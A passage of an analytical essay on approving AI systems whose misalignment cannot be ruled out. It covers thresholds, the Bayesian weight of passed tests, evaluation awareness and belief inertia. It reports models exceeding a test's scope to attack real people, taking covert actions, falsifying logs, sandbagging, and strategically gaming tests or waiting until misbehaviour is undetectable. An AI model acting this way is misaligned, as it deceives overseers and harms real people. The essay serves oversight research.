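A small trial can do this only if behaviour in the trial predicts behaviour at scale, and it might not. The trial could miss rare failures. A flaw that causes serious harm once in a million uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in a trial of 10,000 uses, so a trouble-free trial would lower a 10% probability that the model has the flaw only to about 9.9%. If the flaw exists, a billion uses after release would trigger it about a thousand times. Other failures might need conditions that a small trial lacks, such as many copies working together. A strategic model could also behave well during the trial because it expects wider access afterwards, and a longer trial would not necessarily help.

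Supporters of staged approval can reply that an uninformative trial does little damage. If the trial provides no evidence about behaviour at scale, the approver can keep the system at its present scale and renew or withdraw the approval depending on what happens. This seems right. Even if no available evidence could meet the threshold for a release with a possible loss of 1,000, people can still have the benefits available at a possible loss of 9. The developer will want a wider release, especially if competitors offer more, so the approver has to be willing to keep a system in a trial even when the trial has gone well.

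### Capability thresholds as a substitute for risk

A system too weak to cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever its aims. An approver might therefore measure the system's capabilities, which is easier than determining its aims.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes a risk threshold, which limits how probable and how severe a harm may be, from a capability threshold, which describes abilities that call for additional safety measures. Other industries use risk thresholds. In United States aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

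Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, because they concern what people care about. A company that commits to one in advance will also find it harder to justify accepting more risk later. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a company that must stay below a limit has a motive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise in which the company sets a risk threshold but bases its decisions mainly on capabilities. It uses a model of how harm might occur to work out which capabilities would push the risk above the threshold and which safeguards would bring it back down.

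Under this proposal, someone still estimates the risk, but when setting the capability threshold rather than each time a system comes up for approval. This lets experts criticise the estimate before any particular product depends on it, and prevents a company from adjusting it shortly before a launch. But if nobody makes the estimate, the threshold is arbitrary.

Companies have adopted capability thresholds much more readily than the estimates behind them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks are largely qualitative. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon name a danger but don't specify how much uplift is too much. Legislators have been more exact about harm than about probability. California's Senate Bill 53, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, covers risks that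 could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it gives no figure for how likely that must be.

Could experts now supply the missing estimates? Jackson and colleagues held a workshop on this with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Their own review of research on catastrophic AI risk had found only limited methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios or comparing their importance. The workshop added several reasons for caution:

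- A model covers only the scenarios that someone chose to include, so many current models may give just a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can't show that a system is below a threshold.
- Nobody can check the models against outcomes, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened.
- The data are so sparse that small changes in the assumptions can change the conclusion.

Jackson and colleagues also point out that most models treat the steps of a scenario as independent. This is rarely justified, because a system that is good at one step is likely to be good at the others. Suppose a catastrophe requires a system to succeed at five steps, each with a probability of 10%. If the steps are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 0.001%. If a system that can manage one step can manage them all, it is 10%. In the running example, the first figure would justify approval and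 the second would rule it out. The workshop mainly discussed misuse. For loss of control over AI, there is not yet even a standard list of steps like the one analysts use for cyberattacks.

The participants did find a use for imperfect models. Two models may give very different figures for expected damage even though the same safeguard comes out ahead in both. An approver could use that shared ranking to decide which restrictions to impose, but approval would still depend on whether the best available restrictions are good enough, which the ranking does not show.

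### Acceptable misalignment

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, reject the goal of complete alignment altogether. They write about autonomous robots that keep learning after release, and they use "misalignment" for any conflict with human values, which is broader than the hidden aims of the running example. Such conflicts will keep occurring, they argue. People disagree about who should choose a robot's values and which values to choose, those values change over time, and designers cannot encode every exception. On this broad definition the probability of misalignment is effectively 100%, so it is no help in deciding what to approve.

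Van Lier and colleagues propose asking when the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions is acceptable, and they compare this to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the builder does, but the builder can keep the platforms low and the ground soft. They consider the remaining risk acceptable if it meets three conditions. There must be credible limits to the harm, given how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are and whether the damage can be undone. The risk must be justified to the public. The assessment must stay open to revision, since new dangers can emerge after release, as when hotter summers made some playground equipment hot enough to burn children.

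The demand for justification takes into account who gains the benefit and who bears the loss, which the threshold formula, B / (B + L), leaves out. If a company could gain 1 by exposing people to a loss of 1,000 without their agreement, the formula would give the same threshold as if those people had chosen the risk for themselves. Van Lier and colleagues ask who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it and who can obtain redress. They add that public acceptance of a technology doesn't settle whether its risks are justified, because people may lack information or a realistic alternative.

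Van Lier and colleagues hold that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, while frequent failures can be tolerable if people can contain and repair them. If so, an approver should refuse an unrestricted release with a loss of 1,000 even if p is one in a million, although the expected value of approving would be almost +1. This resembles Peterson's rule against any chance of an intolerable outcome. A developer can meet van Lier and colleagues' standard by credibly bounding the harm. If it cannot, they would have it keep the system off the market, however strong the evidence about the system's aims.

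Their method for introducing robots follows from these conditions. Developers first test a robot and make clear what it can and cannot do. Experts then decide which settings suit it, and an organisation such as a hospital or museum tries it out under supervision. People take it home only after this trial. At every stage, those in charge can change the conditions or stop.

In this method, the experts still need probabilities when they choose a setting, because they have to list possible incidents and assess how likely and how severe each one is. Many of these probabilities are easier to estimate than p. For example, a hospital can count how often a robot blocks a corridor, but not how often it conceals its aims.

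The method is harder to apply to language models than to robots. Van Lier and colleagues compare robots to animals, whose behaviour people can partly anticipate because their bodies limit what they can do. A robot with wheels and one gripper has similar limits. A language model with internet access can do whatever the software it reaches allows, so its limits have to come from restrictions that might fail. Van Lier and colleagues leave systems based on language models to future work.

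### What developers and regulators accept now

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but van Lier and colleagues note that it does not fully determine the principles for making that judgement. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the makers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code does not define these methods and experts have not agreed on what they are. Companies are therefore left to decide how to produce the estimates.

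OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit the code and California law, and builds on the company's older capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" their risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards in place during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. The criterion combines a proxy, the capability level, with a judgement that the safeguards are sufficient.

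In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An approver can no longer argue that such a model is too weak to do serious damage, so the decision depends on whether the safeguards are sufficient.

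How good the safeguards must be depends on p, the probability of misalignment, which the framework does not mention. Suppose that the safeguards prevent all harm from a misaligned system when they work, and that the full loss of 1,000 occurs when they fail. If the benefit is 1 and p is 10%, approval is better than refusal only if the safeguards fail against fewer than 1 in 111 misaligned systems. If p is 1%, the threshold rises to about 1 in 10, and if p is 0.05%, approval is better even without safeguards. Someone who calls a set of safeguards sufficient is acting as if p were low enough for those safeguards, whether or not they have a figure in mind.

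Building inspectors can approve fire exits without estimating the probability of a fire because they apply a code based on long experience of fires, so other people have already done much of the estimating. A defender of this practice might cite inspectors as a precedent, but AI developers have to judge whether their safeguards are sufficient without comparable experience. Developers could make that judgement easier to check by publishing the highest probability of misalignment at which they would still consider their safeguards sufficient. They could do this without claiming to know the actual probability.

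OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring safety documentation before any developer continues an advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument for safety. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants is hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Accepting a safety case is also a judgement, although people disagree about whether it should include a numerical degree of confidence.

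The reviews OpenAI described in November 2026 put staged approval into practice. A model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before employees can use it outside the research environment, and another before the public can. The requirements reported by EconoTimes do not include a probability of misalignment. The company tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions, and before a public release it also examines the alerts from internal use. It has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. It uses judgement to make the trade-off Rudner describes, and acknowledges that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases.

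An earlier stage can be larger than a later one. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI sometimes runs models on a larger scale in research than in public, and gives the example of 10,000 agents working together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Research models also haven't finished their safety training, and they take too many actions for people to review each one. OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring.

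Once employees use a model for their everyday work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in the danger and relies less on isolation from then on. For the public release, it relies on alignment, on classifiers that block dangerous requests, and on investigating problems afterwards. Isolation, the safeguard that depends least on the model's goals, therefore provides most of its protection before customers have the model. When the benefits and the possible loss are largest, the company depends much more on its evidence that the model is aligned, and most of that evidence comes from observing the model's behavior in tests and earlier use.

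## Whether passed tests are evidence when a model may be gaming them

Good behaviour in tests supports approval only to the extent that a misaligned model would have been less likely than an aligned one to behave that way. Most misaligned models would probably fail at least one test in a long series. A strategic one might pass them all by behaving well on purpose, so an approver has to ask how often such a model would pass.

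### What one more pass is worth

Suppose that the probability of misalignment starts at 10%, the top of the range in the running example, and that every misaligned model is strategic. Aligned models pass a certain test 99% of the time, occasionally failing because they misread a task, and strategic models pass it 95% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio lowers the probability of misalignment to 9.6%. In the earlier example, where misaligned systems passed only 33% of the time, a single pass lowered the probability from 10% to 3.6%.

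Whether more tests help depends on how their errors are related. If the errors are independent, the odds of misalignment after n passes are

(1/9) × (0.95 / 0.99)ⁿ.

But a strategic model might be able to pass every test using the same method of deception. In that case, the 5% of strategic models that lack this method fail the first test, the other 95% pass every test, and passing a second test provides no further evidence.

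| Tests passed | Probability of misalignment, independent errors | Probability of misalignment, one disguise for all tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 0.18% | 9.6% |
| 115 | just under 0.1% | 9.6% |

It takes 115 passes to reach the approval threshold if errors are independent, but no number is enough if the same disguise works on every test. The last column assumes that an aligned model that passes the first test also passes the others. If aligned models failed 1% of tests at random, only 37% of them would pass all 100 tests, compared with 95% of the strategic models, so a perfect record would raise the probability of misalignment to about 22%.

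Real tests probably lie between the two columns. Let d be the share of strategic models whose disguise works in every test the evaluators have. However many of those tests a model passes, the combined likelihood ratio can't fall much below d. An approver who starts from a 10% probability of misalignment therefore needs d to be below the earlier limit of 0.009, while one who starts from 1% can accept a d of almost 0.1. The argument that the threshold is unreachable depends heavily on d.

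Tests are still useful against misaligned models that aren't strategic. Suppose the 10% probability of misalignment is split evenly between strategic models, which pass as often as aligned ones, and clumsy models, which are a third as likely as aligned ones to pass each test. Five independent passes reduce the probability that the model is clumsy from 5% to about 0.02%. The total probability of misalignment only falls to 5.3%, because the passes don't help rule out a strategic model.

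### Why one failure outweighs many passes

Failing the test changes the probability of misalignment much more than passing it does. Strategic models fail 5% of the time and aligned ones 1% of the time, so a failure multiplies the odds of misalignment by five and raises the probability from 10% to about 36%. It would take about 39 independent passes to bring it back to 10%.

This asymmetry follows from Bayes' rule. The two probabilities the evaluator might end up with, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the starting 10%. The evaluator expects a pass 98.6% of the time, so a pass can move the probability only a little. A failure is rare, so it has to move the probability a lot to balance the average.

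A failed test is strong evidence of misalignment only if aligned models seldom fail. But an aligned model might fail because it thinks the people in the scenario are simulated and does things to them that it would never do to real people. If this led aligned models to fail 4% of the time, a failure would raise a 10% probability of misalignment only to about 12%.

This excuse can be checked against an incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was assessing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and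 colleagues (2026) re-created the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right. Mentioning a simulation makes a failure weaker evidence only if aligned models would fail for the same reason nearly as often, and it is hard to see why an aligned model would attack people if it could tell, when asked, that they were real.

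Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because better training and awareness of the evaluation can produce the same results. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of the two caused the improvement.

### Santos-Grueiro's impossibility result

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, no set of tests, however large, can settle such disagreements. The proof relies on two definitions.

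In this paper, *evaluation awareness* means that a model's behaviour depends on some signal correlated with the test, such as the wording of the instructions or the format of the questions. The model need not hold any belief about tests or intend to fool anyone, so the definition covers accidental sensitivity as well as strategy.

Two hypotheses about a model are *indistinguishable* under a set of tests if every possible collection of test results has the same probability under both. The hypotheses might be, for example, that the model is aligned everywhere and that it is aligned only in tests.

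The theorem has three assumptions:

1. Evaluators observe the model's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include models whose behaviour can depend on the signal.
3. At least two of the hypotheses agree on the model's behaviour in every tested interaction and disagree about some untested one.

Therefore, no test of behaviour within that set can distinguish those two hypotheses. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the model's responses, averaged over the values the signal might take. Every response has the same probability under both hypotheses, so every transcript does too, and each result has a likelihood ratio of 1.

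The argument depends mainly on Assumption 3, which nearly states the conclusion. The assumption is also true of many things that people test and then trust. A bridge that holds every test load might collapse under a load nobody tried, but engineers have no reason to think that the test loads would happen to miss its weak points. Evaluation awareness is such a reason for AI, since a model that reacts to signs of a test could fail in exactly the cases that the tests leave out.

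The theorem shows that two hypotheses can both fit every test result. It doesn't show how common strategic models are, so the second hypothesis could deserve a probability of 10% or one in a billion. An approver with good evidence that training almost never produces strategic models could accept the theorem and still approve a system. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional and agrees that tests are valuable for finding failures and measuring behaviour within the range they cover.

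A simulation in the same paper shows how large the gap can be. An agent has to cross a grid that contains lava. Guardrails always mark the bridge in the 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One agent always avoids the lava, and another takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%, so an evaluator comparing the test scores would have had no reason to prefer the careful agent. In real use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%.

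Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests can differ from behaviour in use:

V ≤ √(2 × I).

V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. I is the mutual information, or how much the available cues reveal about which setting the model is in. If they reveal nothing, I is zero and the model must behave the same way in both. But even weak cues can allow a large difference in behaviour. If tests and real use are equally common and a model can guess which it is in 60% of the time, its behaviour can differ by up to 20 percentage points. Keeping the difference below one point requires that the model guess correctly no more than about 50.5% of the time. Even one point could be too much if a single action can cause the full loss.

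To show that real language models can fit the theorem, Santos-Grueiro trained a small version of Llama, an open model, to give one harmless label when its instructions announced a test and another when they announced real use. On new questions with the same announcements, the model gave the intended label every time. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It gave no valid label in two-thirds of the cases, and gave the test label in all but one of the remaining 960.

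This shows that ordinary training can produce a model with two modes, one of which never appears in the tests. It doesn't show that such models arise by accident, that this one had hidden aims, or that it could recognise an unannounced test. There may be some hope for evaluators, because the model's behaviour visibly broke down when the announcement was reworded, though a more capable model would probably be less brittle.

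### Noticing a test and acting on it

Evidence about real models is easy to misread because a model can detect a test without changing its behaviour. If it detects every test but behaves as it would outside them, it is as easy to evaluate as a model that never detects one. A model may also adjust its behaviour to tests while seldom mentioning them.

The best-known evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as withholding or distorting task-relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in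 a test. Further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

Suppose the training had no effect on a model that doesn't suspect a test, and that a model that does suspect one never acts covertly. For increased suspicion alone to produce the whole drop, the share of runs without suspicion would have to shrink to about 3% of what it had been. That would be an extreme change, so the training probably made some real difference. But approvers care about how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test, and the study can't isolate that part of the 0.4%.

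*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes similar evidence from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, including one linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This fits the finding for o3, but it is only suggestive, because suppressing a feature could also disrupt a model in other ways.

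A more recent OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect, improving its performance when the stated purpose was correct and worsening it when the purpose was incorrect.

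So a model's awareness of being tested may matter less than what it believes the test rewards. This is reassuring about the six models, since a strategic model should behave better in tests than in use. It is weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, because a strategic model could behave flawlessly in ordinary work for years, and comparing its average behaviour in tests and in use would not expose it.

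In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study for OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about grading or supervision that exists outside a task's story. They examined a stretch of o3's training that came before any safety training and aimed only to make the model more capable. The share of alignment tests that the model recognised as such rose from 2% to 20.6% over that stretch, although the training included no alignment tasks. The share of capability tests that it took for alignment tests stayed at zero. The rate of misaligned actions fluctuated, with no significant net change.

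Metagaming also depended on the model's incentives. In one test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a certain level would block its release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Signs of test awareness rose sharply during training. These signs did not rise in the same way when the researchers told the model that scoring below that level would block its release.

Later alignment training had mixed effects. In three of the tests, the results before that training and in the released model were:

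| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model falsifies a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Whether it claims to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Whether it does badly on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that the apparent success of the log test could mean either that the model learned to behave well for good reasons or that it only stopped writing down its metagaming. They are still working on ways to tell these apart. An approver should lower p in the first case but leave it about where it was in the second.

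*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) studied sabotage more directly. It gave four models the role of research assistant in an AI company and asked them to help with safety research, sometimes on a successor or on the model itself. The tasks left opportunities to do the work badly on purpose. Another model played the users and the software tools. An automated grader flagged a few runs as sabotage, but people checked a sample of these and found only false alarms. Two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, openly refused many of the tasks.

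Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not see its reasoning. They call their results initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage, but add that a model might sabotage only when highly confident that it would not be caught. This caution is appropriate because such a model would have produced the same results.

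By December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) had reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure is not directly comparable with the April study's 17%, because the methods differed and considering a possibility is weaker than believing it. Even so, such frequent suspicion limits what passed tests can show. Suppose a strategic model behaves well whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves half the time otherwise, while a non-strategic model always passes. If the strategic model suspects 96% of tests, it will pass 98% of them, and a pass will lower a 10% probability that a model is strategic only to about 9.8%.

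The 96% alone is not enough to tell whether Mythos 5.2 behaved differently because of its suspicion. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes some evidence from interpretability tools, which examine the computations inside a model. Anthropic's investigators used them on transcripts from its automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the tools linked an internal representation of being in a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. An approver needs that estimate because test results are too favourable if the model is more careful in tests, and too unfavourable if it treats a test as a game.

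Whether a model mentions a test may also become a less reliable sign of whether it has noticed one. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December article, finds that many of the properties that allow people to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so a future model that never mentions a test may still have noticed it.

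### Making tests harder to recognise

More realistic tests, observation in real use, and examination of a model's internals might separate strategic models from aligned ones better than today's tests do. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company already uses fixed sets of tests for known risks, monitors models during training and use, simulates their release, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour.

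Evaluators can make tests much more realistic. Souly and colleagues modelled their simulated workplace closely on a real coding assistant. They showed models pairs of transcripts, one from AISI's use of that assistant and one from the simulation of a similar task, and asked which was the test. Most models did no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the tasks were more sensitive than ordinary work.

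Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, which better simulation can reduce, from suspicion caused by the task itself. Suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable, but it does no harm if the task would look equally suspicious in real use, because the model would then have the same reason to behave well there.

Realistic tests have a second benefit. A strategic model that can't tell tests from real use has to behave the same way in both. If it misbehaves, evaluators may catch it, and if it doesn't, it does no damage while it remains unsure. This protection fails in situations that evaluators can't imitate. A model could wait to misbehave until it controlled something it could verify was real, such as a large sum of money that it had already spent.

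*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes OpenAI's method of testing how a new model responds to real conversations from a recent product, with identifying details removed, instead of invented scenarios. This should make the tests much harder for the model to recognise. But because people had these conversations with an earlier model, they may contain few opportunities for a more capable model to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot use this method because the conversations are private. An approver who wants the most realistic evidence may therefore have to get it from the company seeking approval.

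Developers could also try to make a model less sensitive to the signs of a test. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) trained open models with a penalty on internal representations that revealed whether the model was being tested. This reduced several kinds of test-dependent misbehaviour without measurably reducing usefulness, but the results varied between models. Some behaved better even though their representations still revealed the test, while in others the problem disappeared and then returned as the penalty grew. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes gaming harder but can't guarantee that it stops.

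### Evidence from real use

A model in real use has less reason to suspect a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding agent inside the company, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. Real use can also reveal problems that tests missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI found such problems in a long-running model, and that it paused internal access to the model in 2026.

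This evidence has two drawbacks for approval. Much of it arrives after the decision, unless the approver allows a limited trial first. A strategic model may also behave well during a trial, so the likelihood ratio of a month without incidents depends on whether the model had an opportunity to misbehave that a strategic model would have taken. Without such an opportunity, a strategic model and an aligned one would have behaved identically.

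Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Evaluators could then study a model throughout its development, including stages when it may not yet have learned to hide its reasoning, instead of testing only the final version shortly before release. The March metagaming study shows why this could help, since only someone who can compare versions from different stages of training can see the rise from 2% to 20.6%.

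### Looking inside the model

Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers only behaviour, so it does not apply to evidence from a model's internals. Two models that give identical answers in every test may compute them in different ways, and a good enough readout of those computations could distinguish the models. Such readouts are the most direct way to reduce the share of strategic models that pass every check.

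How accurate a readout must be depends on the starting probability. Suppose that behavioural tests add nothing and that the readout correctly clears 95% of aligned models. To bring a probability of 10% below the threshold, it has to catch more than 99% of strategic models. If the approver's best guess is 1%, catching about 91% is enough. Catching 80% would be impressive, but it would only reduce a 10% probability to about 2.3%.

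It isn't clear that an approver could trust any readout this far. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that a particular internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than to a shortcut or to behaviour that appears only in tests. The readouts of test awareness from Anthropic's audits help show whether Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test and let that shape a choice, but not what the model would do if it stopped suspecting one. A clean readout can also mislead. In Santos-Grueiro's follow-up experiments, when a tool found no sign of a test in a model's internals, this showed only that this kind of tool couldn't extract the information, not that the information was gone.

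Training can also make a readout unreliable. If developers penalise a model whenever a tool detects deception, they may teach it to deceive in ways the tool can't detect. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn of this danger for both internal readouts and written reasoning. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some tools out of training and using them only for the final check.

Researchers also have to measure how many strategic models a readout misses, but they have no collection of confirmed ones to test it on. They can instead plant hidden aims in models and see whether the readout finds them. To be 95% confident that it catches more than 99% of planted aims, they would need it to catch about 300 in a row. Even then, a planted aim might be easier to find than one a model developed by itself.

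## Whether any amount of testing can lower a probability no one can bound

The more probable misalignment could be before testing, the more evidence the tests have to supply. The running example puts the limit at 10%, but some people would say that the evidence doesn't exclude 50% or even 99%. If an approver excludes nothing and uses a credal set containing every probability between 0% and 100%, no test result can lower the upper probability, however informative the tests are. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

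### Why a full range never narrows

The proof is short. Let r be the combined likelihood ratio of all the test results, which can be as small as we like provided it is above zero. By Bayes' rule, the odds of misalignment after testing are r times the odds before. Now pick any probability q strictly between 0 and 1. Someone will arrive at q after the tests if their odds beforehand were

(1 / r) × q / (1 − q).

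These odds are finite and above zero, so they correspond to a prior strictly between 0 and 1. The set contains every such prior, so q is still in the set after testing. Because this holds for every q, testing leaves the bounds of the set at 0 and 1.

If a system passes five independent tests and each pass divides the odds of misalignment by three, r is 1/243. Someone who started at a 99.6% probability of misalignment is now at about 50%, and someone who started at 99.996% is now at about 99%. Both have become much more confident that the system is aligned, but there is always a more pessimistic prior that would leave the probability of misalignment as high after the tests as theirs was before.

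*Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) gives an example with the same structure. Either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly a tenth of them are, and we know nothing about which is true. Each green marble we draw divides the odds of the second possibility by ten. But if we start with a range that includes every probability between 0 and 1 for the second possibility, we will still have that same range after drawing four billion green marbles in a row.

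Under the maxmin rule, the evidence required depends on the top of the range, not its width, so a range of 0.01% to 10% requires exactly the same evidence as a range of 9% to 10%. The table shows how many passes it takes to bring different upper probabilities down to the approval threshold of about 0.1%, again assuming that each pass divides the odds by three.

| Upper probability before testing | Factor by which the evidence must favour alignment | Independent passes needed |
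|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 | 5 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 7 |
| 99% | 99,000 | 11 |
| 99.9999% | about 1 billion | 19 |
| 100% | no finite factor is enough | never |

If good independent tests exist, a model needs to pass surprisingly few of them to overcome extreme pessimism. Each further nine in the upper probability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires about two more passed tests. But if some misaligned models can pass every test with the same disguise, a higher upper probability requires far more evidence. At 99%, the share of misaligned models with such a disguise must be below 1 in 99,000. To support that figure with 95% confidence, researchers would have to plant hidden aims in about 300,000 models, instead of a few hundred, and detect every one.

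### Is every belief stuck?

Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that dropping a few absurd priors doesn't eliminate inertia. The argument starts with a coin of unknown bias that lands heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. If we began with every possible prior, the probability of heads on the next toss can still be anything. The philosopher James Joyce suggested, without endorsing the idea, that we could fix this by excluding priors that make heads or tails nearly certain in advance and those that rule out some biases altogether.

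Vallinder proves that this repair fails. Say we keep only priors that put the probability of heads between 10% and 90%. One of them starts at 89%, with as much weight behind that estimate as a million earlier tosses would give it. After our 1,000 tosses it is still at about 89%. However many times we toss the coin, the set contains a prior firm enough to have hardly moved, so the range never narrows.

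An approver is usually unsure how informative the tests are. In every member of the credal set in the table above, a misaligned system was a third as likely to pass as an aligned one, so any limit below 100% on the probability of misalignment was enough. If the set also includes a member in which misaligned systems pass just as often as aligned ones, the approver also needs a limit on the share of misaligned systems that could pass every test.

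Vallinder then extends the problem to nearly all beliefs. Many people use credal sets because they think a single number goes beyond the evidence. To be consistent, they should begin with every prior that is compatible with having no evidence. The rules that restrict those priors only govern what to believe after learning something else. For example, anyone who knows that an event has a 30% chance should be 30% confident of it. Such rules leave the starting probability of any factual claim completely open. Trusting an expert could narrow it, but the probability that this person is an expert is completely open too. By this argument, we must keep the full range for every claim that our evidence does not logically prove or disprove.

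If belief inertia meant that testing could never bound the risk from an AI system, a regulator couldn't bound the risk from a well-tested bridge either. So belief inertia is a poor argument against approving AI in particular. Anyone who uses it that way needs to explain why starting from the full range of probabilities is appropriate for alignment but not for bridges, and it isn't enough to say that some probabilities are logically possible. Vallinder admits that the result almost follows from how strict the assumptions are, and suggests either letting people choose their starting set of priors partly by judgment or giving some priors more weight than others. The second option would resemble Hill's confidence ranking.

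### Ways to start below 100%

Joyce accepts inertia where ignorance is total: if we really know nothing about a coin, we also don't know what its tosses would tell us. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, agrees about total ignorance but thinks we are almost never in it. With a coin, for instance, we know that the order of the tosses makes no difference. Bradley puts the blame on stubborn priors and proposes a cap on stubbornness. If a prior opinion may count for at most λ tosses, and we have seen h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss lies between

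h / (n + λ) and (h + λ) / (n + λ).

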